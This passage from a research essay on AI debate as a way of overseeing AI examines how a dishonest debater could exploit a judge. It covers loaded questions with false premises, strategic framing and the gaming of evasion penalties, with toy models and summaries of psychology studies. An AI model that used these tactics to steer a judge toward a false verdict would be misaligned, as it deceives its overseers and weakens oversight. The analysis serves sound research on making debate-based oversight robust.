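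Moldovan (2022), in *Questions, Presuppositions and Fallacies*, argues that whether a question is a trick depends on whether the people in the conversation accept its premise, not on whether the premise is true. If two people both wrongly believe that France has a king, one of them plays no trick on the other by asking how old he is. But a questioner who slips in a disputed claim is cheating even if the claim later turns out to be true. Moldovan retells an apocryphal story in which Charles II asked the Royal Society why a dead fish makes a full bowl of water overflow when a live one doesn't. The scientists set about explaining the difference, which doesn't exist. Likewise, a debater who knows more than the judge can still be misled by a question they don't stop to examine.

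Moldovan's test is useful to the manager, who can't see whether the leaks exist but can check whether anyone in the debate has established or admitted them. If nobody has, it is too early to ask which is worse. The test is weak against dishonest debaters, because disputing a true premise is as easy as disputing a false one.

In ordinary conversation, false premises are usually easy to correct. In the entry *Many Questions* in Christian Plantin's dictionary of argumentation, one person asks how the other's weekend by the sea was, and the other explains that they had to postpone it. Nobody thinks the second person is dodging. An earlier analysis treats the fallacy as an argument that begins with the premise that the respondent can only say yes or no. Moldovan objects that this premise is plainly false, since the respondent can reject the question. A loaded question traps people only if they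 don't notice its premise or if something stops them from rejecting it.

Walton gives several cases in which people cannot easily reject the choices they are offered. An exam may not offer "none of the above". Members of a parliament may have to vote yes or no on several measures at once. In one American murder case, police asked a young man with an intellectual disability, "Where did you hide the murder weapon, in the field or the chimney?" He said the chimney because he was under pressure to answer and wanted to please. The police found nothing there, and it later became clear that he had never been near the scene. Their question has the same form as the one about the two leaks.

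The pressure can also come from the questioner. In a story from ancient Greece that Walton retells, Alexinus asked another philosopher whether he had stopped beating his father. The philosopher replied that he hadn't been beating him and hadn't stopped. This was a valid way to reject the premise, but Alexinus demanded a plain yes or no. In an AI debate, no rule prevents a debater from giving this kind of reply, but if the judge penalizes it as evasion, the penalty has nearly the same effect as a rule against it.

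### A small model of the evasion penalty

A judge who can't tell loaded questions from fair ones may still have a good reason to penalize refusals, and a simple model shows when. The model's figures are invented, so it illustrates how the penalty works but doesn't estimate the size of the problem. Using real figures would require measurements of how audiences react to evasion and how AI models handle false premises.

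Suppose both debaters face the same number of questions. The honest debater refuses 5% of fair questions, perhaps through misunderstanding, and 90% of loaded ones, which here means questions with a false premise. The dishonest debater refuses 40% of fair questions, because honest answers would hurt. Only the dishonest debater asks loaded questions, and they make up a share s of the questions that the honest debater faces. The honest debater then refuses at the rate

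0.05(1 − s) + 0.90s = 0.05 + 0.85s.

This equals the dishonest debater's rate of 0.40 when s is 0.35/0.85, or about 0.41. If the judge initially thinks each debater is equally likely to be the honest one, a debater who refuses a question is dishonest with probability 0.40 / (0.45 + 0.85s).

| Share of loaded questions, s | Honest debater's refusals per ten questions | Dishonest debater's refusals per ten questions | Probability that a refusal comes from the dishonest debater |
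|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 89% |
| 0.2 | 2.2 | 4 | 65% |
| 0.4 | 3.9 | 4 | 51% |
| 0.6 | 5.6 | 4 | 42% |
| 0.8 | 7.3 | 4 | 35% |

When a fifth of the questions are loaded, the judge is right on average to count a refusal as a sign of dishonesty. But 35% of refusals come from the honest debater, and about four in five of those are correct rejections of a false premise. The judge penalizes these rejections just as it penalizes dodges. A judge like this could perform well across a hundred debates and still give the wrong verdict in one where the honest debater faced several loaded questions.

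The larger problem is that the opponent chooses s. The model has no penalty for asking loaded questions, so a dishonest debater who knows that the judge penalizes refusals will ask more of them until s passes 0.41, after which the penalty hurts the honest side more. A judge who knew s could instead treat refusals as a sign of honesty, but the dishonest debater could respond by keeping s at about 0.41, where a refusal is not evidence either way. Asking loaded questions is riskier in a real debate than in the model, since a judge who believes the honest debater's correction may penalize the questioner.

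Abolishing the penalty wouldn't solve this, because the dishonest debater's 40% refusal rate depends on the penalty. Suppose the rate rose to 80% without one, while s stayed at 0.2. Then 78% of refusals would come from the dishonest debater, and a judge who had agreed to ignore refusals would be discarding good evidence.

Keeping the penalty, though, would train the honest debater to reject fewer false premises. If its refusal rate on loaded questions fell from 90% to 45%, its overall refusal rate would become 0.05 + 0.40s. With s at 0.2, the probability that a refusal comes from the dishonest debater would rise from 65% to 75%. Developers who checked how well refusals predicted dishonesty would conclude that the judge's penalty had become more accurate, but the increase would have come from the honest debater accepting 55% of false premises instead of 10%.

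### What changes if the judge can spot loaded questions

Now go back to the honest debater who rejects 90% of loaded questions, and suppose that the judge recognises half of those questions and ignores any refusal to answer them. The honest debater's refusals that still count against it occur at the rate

0.05(1 − s) + 0.90s × 0.5 = 0.05 + 0.40s.

The dishonest debater now has to raise s to 0.875, rather than 0.41, before the penalty turns against the honest side. If the judge recognises more than about 56% of loaded questions, the dishonest debater can't reach that point even by asking only loaded questions. The penalty can therefore favour the honest side on average even when the judge is far from perfect, although the honest debater still loses something each time the judge misses a loaded question.

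This is the same formula as for the debater that had learned to reject half as many false premises. A developer who saw only the refusals that counted against each side couldn't tell whether the judge had learned to recognise loaded questions or the honest debater had learned to accept them. To find out, the developer would have to check how the debater responds to questions with premises known to be false.

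The judge must also avoid excusing dodges. If it recognises half of the loaded questions but mistakes a quarter of the fair ones for loaded, the threshold drops from 0.875 to about 0.64. If it mistakes half of the fair ones, the threshold returns to 0.41, because the judge is excusing refusals at random. A dishonest debater can encourage these mistakes by repeating the honest debater's answer, "There are no leaks", in response to fair questions.

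## How far does framing move people's judgments, and does an opposing frame cancel it?

A debater can steer a judge without asking a loaded question. In the software debate, the dishonest debater could describe the manager's choice as "whether to gamble with customers' data", and the honest debater could describe it as whether to leave a serious bug in place. Psychologists and political scientists have spent decades measuring how far such descriptions move people. Some of their experiments give people two opposing descriptions, which is closer to a debate.

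### Two kinds of framing

Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, separates two effects that researchers often treat as one. In equivalence framing, people change their preference when the same information is put in different words. They may like an economic programme when told it will produce 95% employment and dislike it when told it will produce 5% unemployment. In emphasis framing, a speaker stresses some of the relevant considerations, and people base their opinion on those. Someone who thinks of a Ku Klux Klan rally as a matter of free speech may want to permit it, but may want to stop it after hearing about public safety.

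A debater's control over a question mostly resembles emphasis framing. If the dishonest debater says that the change failed 3% of its tests, the honest debater can answer that it passed 97%, and the manager can see without reading any code that the two figures agree. But data security and an unfixed bug are different considerations, so the manager has to decide how much each should count. The misleading argument about the melting iceberg also worked by emphasis.

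The order of questions can have a similar effect. In an old American survey that Druckman describes, 36% of people said they would let Communist reporters from abroad work in the United States. The figure rose to 73% when interviewers first asked whether a Communist country should admit American reporters. That added question made fairness between the two countries seem relevant, though it contained no falsehood and gave people no reason to change their minds. A debater who chooses which subquestion the judge considers first could use the same method.

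Druckman also distinguishes the frame a speaker uses from the frame in a listener's mind. A debater chooses the frame they use, but has framing control only if the judge adopts it. The experiments measure how often people adopt a speaker's frame and how much it changes their answers.

### The disease problem

The best-known experiment on equivalence framing is in *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Participants imagined that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, so it would also save 200 on average.

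Of the people who read this version, 72% chose the certain programme. Another group read about the same two programmes in terms of deaths. Under the certain programme, 400 people would die, and under the gamble there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the gamble and 22% chose the certain programme. Changing "saved" to "die" reduced the share choosing the certain programme by 50 percentage points.

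The effect is real, but the disease problem is an unusually large example. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* with 36 samples totalling more than 6,000 people. The difference was about 0.6 standard deviations, roughly half the original. That is a gap of around 25 percentage points between the two groups when opinion is evenly divided. Kühberger (1998), in *The Influence of Framing on Risky Decisions*, combined 136 papers covering nearly 30,000 participants and found an average effect of about 0.3 standard deviations, or some 13 points. Kühberger also found that the disease problem's wording and numbers produce one of the strongest framing effects on record.

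Even 13 points could matter in training. In Kenton and colleagues' work, eight judge votes set a debater's reward, so 13 points is about one vote. If an AI judge reacted to wording as people do, a debater could gain that vote just by rephrasing.

In the studies Druckman reviews, people are less susceptible to framing if they have high cognitive ability, hold strong attitudes on the matter or take a moment to think before they choose. In one experiment, the disease problem produced the usual framing effect when the researchers called it medical research, but no effect when they called it statistical research. Framing effects also tend to disappear when people have to give a reason for their choice, so a developer could ask judges to write down their reasons before voting, which takes little effort. But these findings concern equivalence framing, and a judge who has accepted a misleading set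 of considerations can still give reasons based on them.

Druckman's experiment shows that other information can overwhelm a frame. He gave 344 students the disease problem. For some, he replaced the labels "Program A" and "Program B" with the names of the student's political party and the opposing one.

| Labels on the programmes | Chose the certain programme, "saved" wording | Chose the certain programme, "die" wording | Gap due to wording |
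|---|---|---|---|
| Program A (certain), Program B (gamble) | 68% | 24% | 44 points |
| Own party (certain), opposing party (gamble) | 74% | 59% | 15 points |
| Opposing party (certain), own party (gamble) | 29% | 18% | 11 points |

The party labels cut the effect of wording by about two-thirds or more. But swapping the labels shifted choices by 45 points under the "saved" wording and 41 under the "die" wording, almost as much as the wording had shifted them without labels. A party's endorsement may be a sensible guide in politics, but as Druckman acknowledges, people who rely on it may expose themselves to manipulation by the party. In a debate, too, a drop in the effect of wording doesn't show that the judge has started to rely on the evidence, because the judge may be relying on which debater seems more confident.

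### When the frame changes what counts

Druckman argues that emphasis framing doesn't by itself show that people are incompetent. Someone who turns against a rally after hearing public safety emphasized may just have learned of a good reason to oppose it, whereas someone who prefers 95% employment to 5% unemployment has made a mistake, because these are the same outcome. When a debate has a correct answer, we can be stricter and count an emphasis as harmful if it turns a right verdict into a wrong one, however reasonable it sounded.

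*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2022) combined 138 political experiments and found that framing had medium-sized effects on people's attitudes and emotions, but negligible effects on their behavior. A judge's verdict has consequences, as an action does, but it is a stated opinion, so the results for attitudes are probably the better guide. Kinder and Nelson's *Experimental Investigations of Opinion Frames and Survey Responses*, an earlier report to the board of a long-running American election survey, compared questions based on the rival frames that politicians were using. It found small but consistent effects, which only occasionally shifted the overall balance of opinion.

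A frame can also change people's reasons without changing their answer. In a study by Kinder and Sanders that Druckman describes, white Americans opposed affirmative action whether the researchers presented it as an undeserved advantage or as reverse discrimination. Under the first description, their opposition depended largely on racial attitudes, and under the second on how far they thought the policy threatened their own group's interests. A developer who compared only verdicts would miss this change. It could still affect the debate, because an honest debater who keeps answering the judge's original concern will not address the one the judge has now.

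Researchers have disagreed about why emphasis works, and the answer affects how an honest debater can respond. One theory is that a frame makes some considerations easier to recall, and people then use whatever comes to mind. This theory draws on experiments like one from 1977 in which people memorised words such as "adventurous" or "reckless", supposedly for a separate study, and then read about a man who had driven in a demolition derby. Those who had memorised the flattering words judged him more kindly. If framing worked like this, a debater could win by repetition, and the opponent could counter it only by repeating something else.

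Druckman objects that nobody in the memory experiments was framing an issue. The participants saw no connection between the words and the man, whereas an audience usually knows that a speaker is making a case. When Nelson, Oxley and their colleagues tested political frames directly, they found no evidence that ease of recall explained the effect. Their participants seemed to think consciously about how important each consideration was. This is better for debate, because an honest debater can argue that a consideration matters less than it appears to. But people can still weigh considerations wrongly when they do it consciously, as the manager might by thinking hard about data security without knowing how likely a leak is.

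People also resist frames that conflict with what they already believe. In an experiment by Gross, participants read an article about the 1992 Los Angeles riots that blamed either the rioters' character or social conditions. Unprejudiced readers rejected the article that blamed character and became more liberal in their views on race and welfare, perhaps because they had thought of counterarguments. The manager lacks this defence, because people often have long-held views on race or free speech but rarely on whether a particular line of code writes to a private file.

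### When two frames meet

In most of the experiments so far, each participant saw only one frame. Sniderman and Theriault objected that politics rarely works this way. In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004), they reported experiments in American opinion surveys in which some respondents got one frame, some got its rival and others got both. One experiment asked about government spending on the poor. Respondents tended to support more spending if the question mentioned giving poor people a chance to get ahead, and to oppose it if the question mentioned higher taxes. Another experiment asked about a rally by an extremist group, using free speech and the risk of violence as the opposing frames.

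The respondents who got both frames tended to choose the side that fitted their own political principles, so liberals and conservatives divided much as one would expect. On this evidence, an opposing frame does more than cancel the first, because it reminds people that there are two sides and helps them work out which one they agree with.

Druckman found something similar for equivalence framing in *Political Preference Formation* (2004). Participants answered several problems, including the disease problem. Some saw one wording and answered alone, and they showed the usual framing effects. Others saw one wording and then a restatement in the opposite terms. The rest discussed the problem in groups of four before answering. In some groups everyone had read the same wording, and in others two people had read each version. The restatement and the mixed groups greatly reduced the framing effects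 and often removed them. Discussion among people who had all read the same wording did so less reliably.

Discussion reliably protected people from framing only when someone in the group had started from the other description. If both debaters argue within the dishonest debater's frame, even a long, vigorous debate may protect the judge no better than a discussion among people who had all read the same wording. OpenAI's 2020 rule that debaters write simultaneously should help prevent this.

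The opposing frames in these studies were usually about equally strong. Chong and Druckman let their strength vary in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), which reports experiments with adults and college students on two issues, a proposal to limit urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. They first had other people rate possible arguments, then picked some that seemed strong and some that seemed weak. On urban growth, the strong arguments included preserving open space (in favour) and raising economic costs (against). The weak ones included building stronger communities (in favour) and voters not being competent to decide such a complicated matter (against).

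Chong and Druckman then varied which frames people saw and how often. People who saw two opposing strong frames held opinions close to those of people who had seen neither. When people saw a strong frame and an opposing weak one, their opinions moved towards the strong one, even if they saw the weak one more often. Sometimes the weak frame pushed people towards the other side. Chong and Druckman concluded that a frame's quality mattered more than its frequency, and that competition between frames changes their effects without eliminating them.

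The result suggests that people weigh what they read and that repeating a slogan is not enough to persuade them. But "strong" here means only that people in a pretest found the argument persuasive. In *Framing Theory*, a review from the same year, Chong and Druckman warned against assuming that strong frames are intellectually or morally better, since a frame can be strong because it exaggerates or plays on fear. The open-space argument beat the weak arguments against the proposal, but the experiment could not show that limiting urban growth was the right policy. If "whether to gamble with customers' data" is the stronger frame in this sense, the manager may well follow it even after hearing the honest debater's alternative.

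### How timing changes the result

An opposing frame also corrects less well if people hear it much later. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman presented competing messages about urban growth and the Patriot Act, the American surveillance law, either together or separated by days or weeks. Messages received together cancelled out, but when time passed between them, most people gave more weight to the latest because the effect of the earlier one had faded. *What a Difference a Day Made?*, a University of Amsterdam study of 1,324 people, also found that the latest of several competing news frames had the most influence.

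Other people in the 2010 experiments evaluated the messages as they received them. They formed more stable opinions and gave the earlier messages more weight. In *Counter-Framing Effects*, Chong and Druckman later studied how the timing and repetition of a reply affect its success, and found that the best strategy depends on the audience. People motivated to form strong opinions in response to the first frame tend to defend those opinions against a later one, so even a good reply may come too late to persuade them.

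Most AI debates are closer to the condition in which people received both messages together. The judge reads both sides within minutes or hours and can reread the transcript, which should limit forgetting. A debate spread over several sessions would lose some of this protection, and so might one in which the judge votes after each round, because the judge could form an opinion early and start defending it. A developer could reduce this risk by asking for a vote only at the end, but might then have no record of which exchange changed the judge's mind. OpenAI's recursive debates had another weakness, because the judge decided on the final round alone, which might no longer include the considerations that mattered most.

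### From survey respondents to a debate judge

Making two frames cancel achieves less in a debate than in an opinion study. Chong and Druckman compared people who had seen two frames with people who had seen none. If the groups' averages match, competition has removed the effect of framing. But if the manager would be right about software changes half the time without any debate, two frames that cancel perfectly would leave the manager still right half the time. Cancellation keeps framing from making the manager's judgments worse, but the manager still needs evidence to identify the safe changes.

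Sniderman and Theriault's result also doesn't transfer easily to AI debate. When their respondents saw opposing frames, they returned to principles they already held, which may be the best outcome for a political opinion. But the manager holds no principle that implies anything about the log file, so he or she may just pick the debater who seems more sensible.

An average can also hide individual errors. If one frame moves half of the judges towards the right answer and the opposing frame moves the other half away from it by the same amount, the average doesn't change. But a single debate usually has one judge, who may be among those moved away from the right answer. A vote among several judges would help if their errors were independent, but a frame that appeals to most people would mislead most of the panel in the same direction.

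Other differences favour debate. People in these experiments typically read a short message or survey question, couldn't question whoever wrote it and earned nothing extra for being right. A debate judge can have an hour, a transcript and a reason to care about accuracy. The opposing messages in the experiments also mostly didn't address each other. One mentioned open space and another mentioned costs, but neither explained why the other consideration was misleading. An honest debater can do that directly, by pointing out that the file never leaves the server, so the change doesn't gamble with anyone's data. If people do weigh considerations consciously, an explanation like this should work better than just raising a different consideration. OpenAI's human debates showed that time and motivation aren't enough without such an explanation.

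The greatest difference that could make framing more powerful in AI debate is that a trained debater can search for frames. Chong and Druckman tested a few arguments that people had thought of in advance. Training tries a huge number of openings on the judge and reinforces whatever wins, so the typical frame in a trained debate could be stronger than the strongest one in their experiments.

Whether this helps the liar depends on how many usable frames each side has. Suppose, for illustration, that frames vary in persuasiveness along a bell curve and each debater uses the best one it can find. The best of 10 frames is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.51 above it. An honest debater can use only frames that don't mislead. If that leaves 10 where the dishonest debater has 100, the dishonest side gains an advantage of

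2.51 − 1.54 = 0.97

standard deviations of frame strength. Now suppose that frames which fit the facts are also more persuasive on average, by an amount b, because they survive the opponent's attacks. The honest debater has the stronger frame on average if b is greater than 0.97. The central claim in the 2018 proposal, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, amounts here to a bet that b is large.

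The dishonest side's advantage shrinks slowly as both sides search more, falling only to about 0.73 with 100 honest frames against 1,000 dishonest ones. If a few frames are far more persuasive than a bell curve would predict, the advantage could grow instead. The honest side could also have more usable frames from the start, since a false answer may have few that survive a competent reply. We can't tell from the political experiments which of these is true, because the researchers chose the frames and matched them by persuasiveness, with no correct answer to compare them with.

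The experiments also don't measure the penalty for leaving an opponent's question unanswered. Someone who supported the urban growth proposal could talk about open space and never mention economic costs, because no opponent was demanding a reply. If the dishonest debater asks, "How much of a gamble with customers' data is acceptable?", an honest debater who talks about the unfixed bug offers the manager a competing frame, but the manager may also notice that the debater hasn't answered the question.

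## Do audiences notice evasion, and do they punish the right speakers?

The manager can only penalize a dodge after noticing it, and may have forgotten the question by the time the answer ends. Psychologists have measured how often listeners forget the question and how they judge a speaker who openly refuses to answer. It is harder to tell whether people also mark down a speaker who is right to refuse, because the experiments have mostly used fair questions.

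### Dodges that listeners miss

In *The Artful Dodger*, Rogers and Norton (2011) ran four experiments using the same short speech. Participants watched or listened to a mock political debate. The first speaker answered a question about education. The second speaker was asked about either health care or illegal drugs and gave the same reply either way. He began with "I am glad you asked me about this" and then discussed the cost of health care. Participants had to identify the topic of the second speaker's question from four options: education, health care, drugs or the War on Terror.

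In the first experiment, 333 people watched the debate online. Among those who heard the health care question, 85% identified it correctly. Among those who heard the drugs question, only 45% did, and 40% chose health care, so many of them had apparently inferred the question from the answer.

The instructions participants received made a large difference to whether they could identify the drugs question. Among those told to pay attention to whether they liked the speakers, 25% identified it, which is what random guessing would produce. The figure was 39% among those given no particular goal and 69% among those told to check whether the speakers answered their questions. Rogers and Norton conclude that listeners normally focus on judging the speaker, which leaves little attention for checking whether the answer is relevant.

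Their second experiment, with 243 people in a laboratory, added a question about the War on Terror, which has much less to do with health care. The third, with 275 people online, added a version in which the speaker answered the right question but with pauses and "um"s. In both experiments, participants also rated how honest, capable, likeable and trustworthy the speaker seemed.

| Experiment | Question | Reply about health care | Identified the question | Average rating (1 to 6) |
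|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Health care | Fluent | 82% | 3.46 |
| Second | Drugs | Fluent | 54% | 3.28 |
| Second | War on Terror | Fluent | 70% | 2.75 |
| Third | Health care | Fluent | 84% | 3.31 |
| Third | Health care | Halting | 84% | 2.78 |
| Third | Drugs | Fluent | 67% | 3.24 |

Dodging the drugs question lowered the speaker's rating by 0.18 points in one experiment and 0.07 in the other, and neither difference was statistically significant. Dodging the War on Terror question lowered it by 0.71 points, about half a standard deviation. Participants who remembered that question rated him lower than those who didn't, so the penalty seems to come from noticing the dodge. Causation could also run the other way, if people who disliked him listened more critically and so remembered the question.

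The halting speaker's only fault was his delivery, yet he scored well below the fluent dodger. His score of 2.78 was almost the same as that of the man who answered a question about terrorism by talking about health care. The comparison is rough, because one experiment used audio in a laboratory and the other used video online, but it suggests that a judge's low rating is a poor guide to whether a speaker has answered the question.

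In the fourth experiment, some of the 288 participants could see the text of the question on screen during the reply, which raised correct identification of the drugs question from 39% to 88%. Debate designers could easily copy this, but without reported ratings from this experiment, we don't know whether viewers who caught the dodge trusted the speaker less.

All four experiments used the same speech and the same drugs question, so we can't tell how much the percentages would change with other material. They also measured whether people remembered the question, which isn't quite the same as noticing a dodge. Someone could remember the drugs question and still think a speech about health care was a fair answer to it.

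The biggest difference from AI debate is that these participants couldn't go back over the exchange. Rogers and Norton gave the written reply to another 48 people and asked which question it fitted, and 94% chose health care. A manager with a transcript is more like those 48 readers, but the judges in OpenAI's human debates still lost track of objections.

A transcript also helps less when the dodge stays on the topic. Clayman (2001), in *Answers and evasions*, studied more than 100 American and British news interviews. In one, John Deutch, the US deputy secretary of defense, was asked about chemical weapons in the Gulf War and denied any "widespread use" against American troops. Asked whether there had been any use at all, he denied any "offensive use". Asked next about accidental exposure, he went back to denying that it was widespread. Each denial sounded like an answer but was narrower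 than the question. A dishonest debater defending a change that leaks data could likewise say that it causes "no widespread leak". The interviewer exposed the pattern only by asking repeatedly, as a cross-examiner could.

### What an open refusal costs

None of Rogers and Norton's speakers refused openly, as a debater who rejects a premise must. In *Hiding personal information reveals the worst* (2016), John, Barasz and Norton report seven experiments on refusals. According to the Harvard Gazette (2016), participants chose between someone who gave truthful but embarrassing answers, about drug-taking or bad grades for example, and someone who wouldn't answer. They preferred the person who confessed, even after learning that the other had been hiding something less unpleasant. Discover magazine describes an experiment in which participants acting as employers preferred to hire a candidate who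 admitted using drugs rather than one who left the question unanswered.

The penalty arose when people chose to hide something, and it worked by lowering trust. This suggests that a judge's reaction to a debater who rejects a premise might depend on whether the judge believes the rejection. A debater who says there are no leaks is saying there is nothing to hide. If the manager believes this, the debater won't seem to be withholding anything and should escape the penalty. Otherwise, the debater looks like the job candidate who left the question blank.

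The manager could also go wrong by rewarding frankness. In the software debate, the reply that sounds most like a confession is "The one in the log file, and it's minor", which is false. A manager who reacts as the participants in these experiments did may trust the debater who admits to an imaginary leak more than the one who truthfully denies it. This is an inference, because everyone who confessed in the experiments was telling the truth.

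In *The economic and interpersonal consequences of deflecting direct questions* (2020), Bitterly and Schweitzer report eight experiments on awkward questions, such as whether someone has other job offers. People answered honestly, lied, declined to answer, or deflected by asking another question. Declining openly, as in "I would rather not answer that question", harmed trust and liking more than deflecting did. Deflecting also did less harm than a discovered lie, and when the question was about a person's past untrustworthy behaviour, it could work out better than an honest answer.

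Bitterly and Schweitzer explain this by saying that people think a speaker who asks a question back wants information, but suspect one who declines to answer of hiding it. Bitterly told Knowledge at Wharton that most people never returned to their original question after a deflection, even when they stood to earn money by doing so. The dishonest debater in OpenAI's iceberg debate used the same tactic by asking what "the density varying" meant.

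An honest debater might be able to use a counter-question too. "Which line sends that file off the server?" challenges the premise that there is a leak, but sounds like a request for information. If people react to it as they reacted to other counter-questions, they would penalize it less than a flat refusal. It would also make the opponent produce evidence. But a dishonest debater can ask the same question about a leak that exists.

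Clementson tested how people react when a politician evades a question in a news interview. The Psychologist reports that participants watched a politician answer every question, change the topic on one of them, or give a terse "no comment". About 200 students and 200 older Americans took part, and both groups trusted the politician less after either kind of evasion, including the open refusal. Changing the topic reduced trust here, unlike the dodged drugs question in Rogers and Norton's study, perhaps because the change was easier to notice.

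In all this work, the speakers refused to answer questions that had true answers. The published accounts mention no speaker who told the questioner that the question rested on a mistake. The refusals also came with unusually little explanation. In Clayman's interviews, people who declined to answer nearly always gave a reason, usually one that blamed circumstances, such as research that nobody had done yet or a lack of time. Refusing without a reason was rare and could seem extremely hostile. "No comment" is therefore close to the worst way of refusing, and rejecting a premise and giving a reason may be penalized much less.

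### When someone accuses the speaker of dodging

In a debate, the judge often won't have to notice a non-answer alone, because the opponent will point it out, which helps if the accusation is fair. Clementson's *The power of political journalists as deception detectors* tests the effect of accusations, including false ones. In one experiment, 209 voters saw a journalist accuse a politician of deception, sometimes wrongly. Their judgment of the politician depended on whether they thought the journalist had a motive to deceive. In another, 259 voters saw a journalist falsely accuse a politician of evasion, and the politician either refuted the accusation or let it pass. The refutation made no difference to most voters, only to those who thought the politician's manner looked either very deceptive or not deceptive at all.

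Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the honest debater's position, since a truthful speaker rejects a falsehood and gets no detectable credit for it. But the falsehood was an open charge about the politician's conduct rather than an assumption hidden in a question. Also, if the 259 voters split evenly into two groups, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit from refuting the charge.

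False accusations of evasion may be common where both sides gain by making them. Clementson examined the times one candidate accused the other of dodging in 14 American presidential debates from 1996 to 2012. Scientific American reports that the accused candidate had gone off-topic only a third of the time, and even then had mentioned the topic of the question. Clementson concluded that most of the accusations were unfair. That conclusion is too generous to the candidates, because a speaker can stay on topic without answering the question, as Deutch did when asked about chemical weapons.

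Accusations can also backfire. Grady College's *5 ways politicians benefit from really hostile media interviews* (2025) describes three experiments by Clementson and Zhao in which a partisan interviewer accused a politician from the other side of deceptive dodging. The accusation made the politician's supporters trust the politician more. The manager in the software debate supports neither debater, so this loyalty wouldn't affect the manager's judgment. But the experiments fit the earlier finding that people discount an accuser who seems to have a motive.

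An honest debater who rejects an opponent's loaded question should have some protection, because the judge knows that the opponent is trying to win. The protection is weaker when the judge asks the loaded question in good faith, because there is no hostile questioner to suspect. The debater's correction then contradicts the judge, who may mistake it for evasion even if the opponent never suggests it.

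Giving a reason for not answering doesn't always stop the questioning either. In the 1988 vice-presidential debate, which Clayman analyses, a journalist asked Dan Quayle what he would do first if he suddenly had to take over as president. Quayle said he would pray and talk to the president's people and then turned to his qualifications. When the journalist asked what he would do next, Quayle objected that it was improper to go into the specifics of a hypothetical. Another journalist replied that this situation was the reason they were all there, and asked again. The objection was weak and deserved the challenge, but an opponent can challenge a sound objection the same way, and a judge who doesn't know the subject will see a debater under growing pressure to answer.

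### What counts as a non-answer

Whether someone has evaded a question depends partly on how evasion is defined, and researchers treat premise rejection very differently in their definitions. *Evasion In Question-Answer Argumentation* (1998) points out that argumentation theorists had long studied complicated questions as fallacies but had paid less attention to problems in answers. Researchers who studied evasive answers mostly focused on politicians, whom they expected to avoid fair questions.

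Janet Bavelas and her colleagues attributed evasion to the speaker's situation. In their theory, people equivocate (speak vaguely or indirectly) when every direct reply would have bad consequences. For example, a guest who dislikes the host's cooking may call the dish "unusual" to avoid both lying and giving offence. A loaded question puts an honest debater in the same position. The theory therefore predicts that honest debaters will sometimes sound vague, and that a judge who treats vagueness as a sign of lying will make mistakes when questions are loaded.

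Peter Bull and Kate Mayer based their 1993 typology of non-replies on interviews with Margaret Thatcher and Neil Kinnock. Its categories include ignoring the question, declining to answer, making a political point and attacking the question, for example by saying that it is based on a false premise. Researchers using the typology can therefore distinguish rejecting a premise from changing the subject, but both still count as failures to reply. Bull later found, across five studies, that politicians gave clear replies to only 39–46% of questions in televised interviews, compared with 70–89% for people who weren't politicians. Any politician who rightly corrected a false premise lowered the politicians' rate.

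Clayman is more careful about the word "evasion" because it implies wrongdoing. An interviewer may treat a reply as evasive that the speaker considers a valid way to handle a flawed question. Clayman therefore calls a reply evasive only if the people in the interview treat it as inadequate, and otherwise uses neutral words such as "resist" and "sidestep". This definition suits a study of how interviews unfold, but it can't be used to identify an unfair penalty, because a correction counts as an evasion even when the interviewer is wrong to treat it as one.

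Clayman mainly distinguishes between resisting a question openly and resisting it covertly, and rejecting a premise can be either. When asked whether prisoners of war were being beaten, a Serbian spokesman complained that the question made his side seem like "the most awful creatures on earth". Clayman classes this as open resistance. The spokesman attacked a fair question and didn't deny the beatings.

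Clayman's covert cases include a speaker who counters a question's presupposition. An interviewer asked the miners' leader Arthur Scargill for the difference between his Marxism and a rival's Communism. Scargill replied, "The difference is that it's the press that constantly call me Marxist", and added that he had never given himself that description. Repeating the word "difference" made this sound like a direct answer, but a man can be a Marxist without ever having called himself one. So even when a speaker really does reject a premise, the judge needs to check exactly what the speaker has denied.

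Clayman expects that when a speaker resists a question, audiences will suspect the speaker has something to hide. He supports this with examples of hostile press coverage but leaves it to others to study audience reactions systematically.

### Labels with no place for a false premise

Recent work in computing has tried to detect evasion automatically. The main resource is the CLARITY dataset, which contains American presidents' answers to interview questions between 2006 and 2023, along with the questions. In 2026, teams competed to build systems for this data in a shared task. People had labelled each answer with one of nine categories, which *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) lists under three broader classes. An explicit answer is a clear reply. Declining, claiming ignorance and asking for clarification are clear non-replies. The ambivalent class covers implicit, general and partial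 answers, dodging, and deflection, which here means shifting to a different point.

None of the nine is for rejecting a premise. The table shows where replies to "Which of this change's two data leaks is worse?" would probably go.

| Reply | Probable label | Broader class |
|---|---|---|
| "The one in the log file, and it's minor." | Explicit | Clear reply |
| "The change passed every test and fixes a serious bug." | Dodging or deflection | Ambivalent |
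| "I'd rather not compare them." | Declining to answer | Clear non-reply |
| "Which leaks do you mean?" | Clarification | Clear non-reply |
| "There are no leaks. Both lines write to a file that never leaves the server." | Explicit, deflection or declining | Any of the three |

The false concession gets the best label, and it is unclear which label the truthful correction should get. The labels record only whether an answer supplies the information requested, not whether the question deserved an answer or whether the answer was true. That isn't a fault given the scheme's purpose, but a developer who used such a classifier to penalize evasion during debate training would reward debaters for accepting false premises.

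In *PolERo*, Ștefan and Nisioi (2026) applied the same labels to 3,574 questions and answers from five Romanian presidents. Their worked example comes close to the missing category. A journalist asked whether forests were a matter of national security, and the president replied that they were a matter of "national spirit". They label this reply as deflection because it moves away from the question's premise "without explicitly rejecting it". They evidently distinguish deflection from explicit rejection, but an annotator would still have to give an explicit rejection one of the nine labels.

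Annotators also disagree about the existing labels. The usual measure of agreement is Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports English kappas of 0.64 for the three classes and 0.48 for the nine labels. *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) notes that, for part of the data, the dataset keeps three people's separate labels for the type of evasion, so the disagreement is visible there.

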